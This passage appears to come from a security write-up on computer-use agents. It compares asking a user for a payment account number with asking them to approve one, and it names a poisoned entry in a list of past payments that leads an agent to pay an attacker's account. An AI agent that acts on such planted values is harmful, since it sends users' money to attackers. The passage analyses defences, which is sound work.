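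Asking the user early has the same advantage as SA-CUA's method, because the user supplies the value without first seeing the attacker's version. For the Whole Foods payment, "What is the account number?" is a better question than "Pay account 4471?" because a hurried user can approve the second with a click. But the first question takes the user more effort, and finding the number was part of the job the user gave the agent. If the user copies the number from the same list of past payments, it is no safer than if the agent had copied it.
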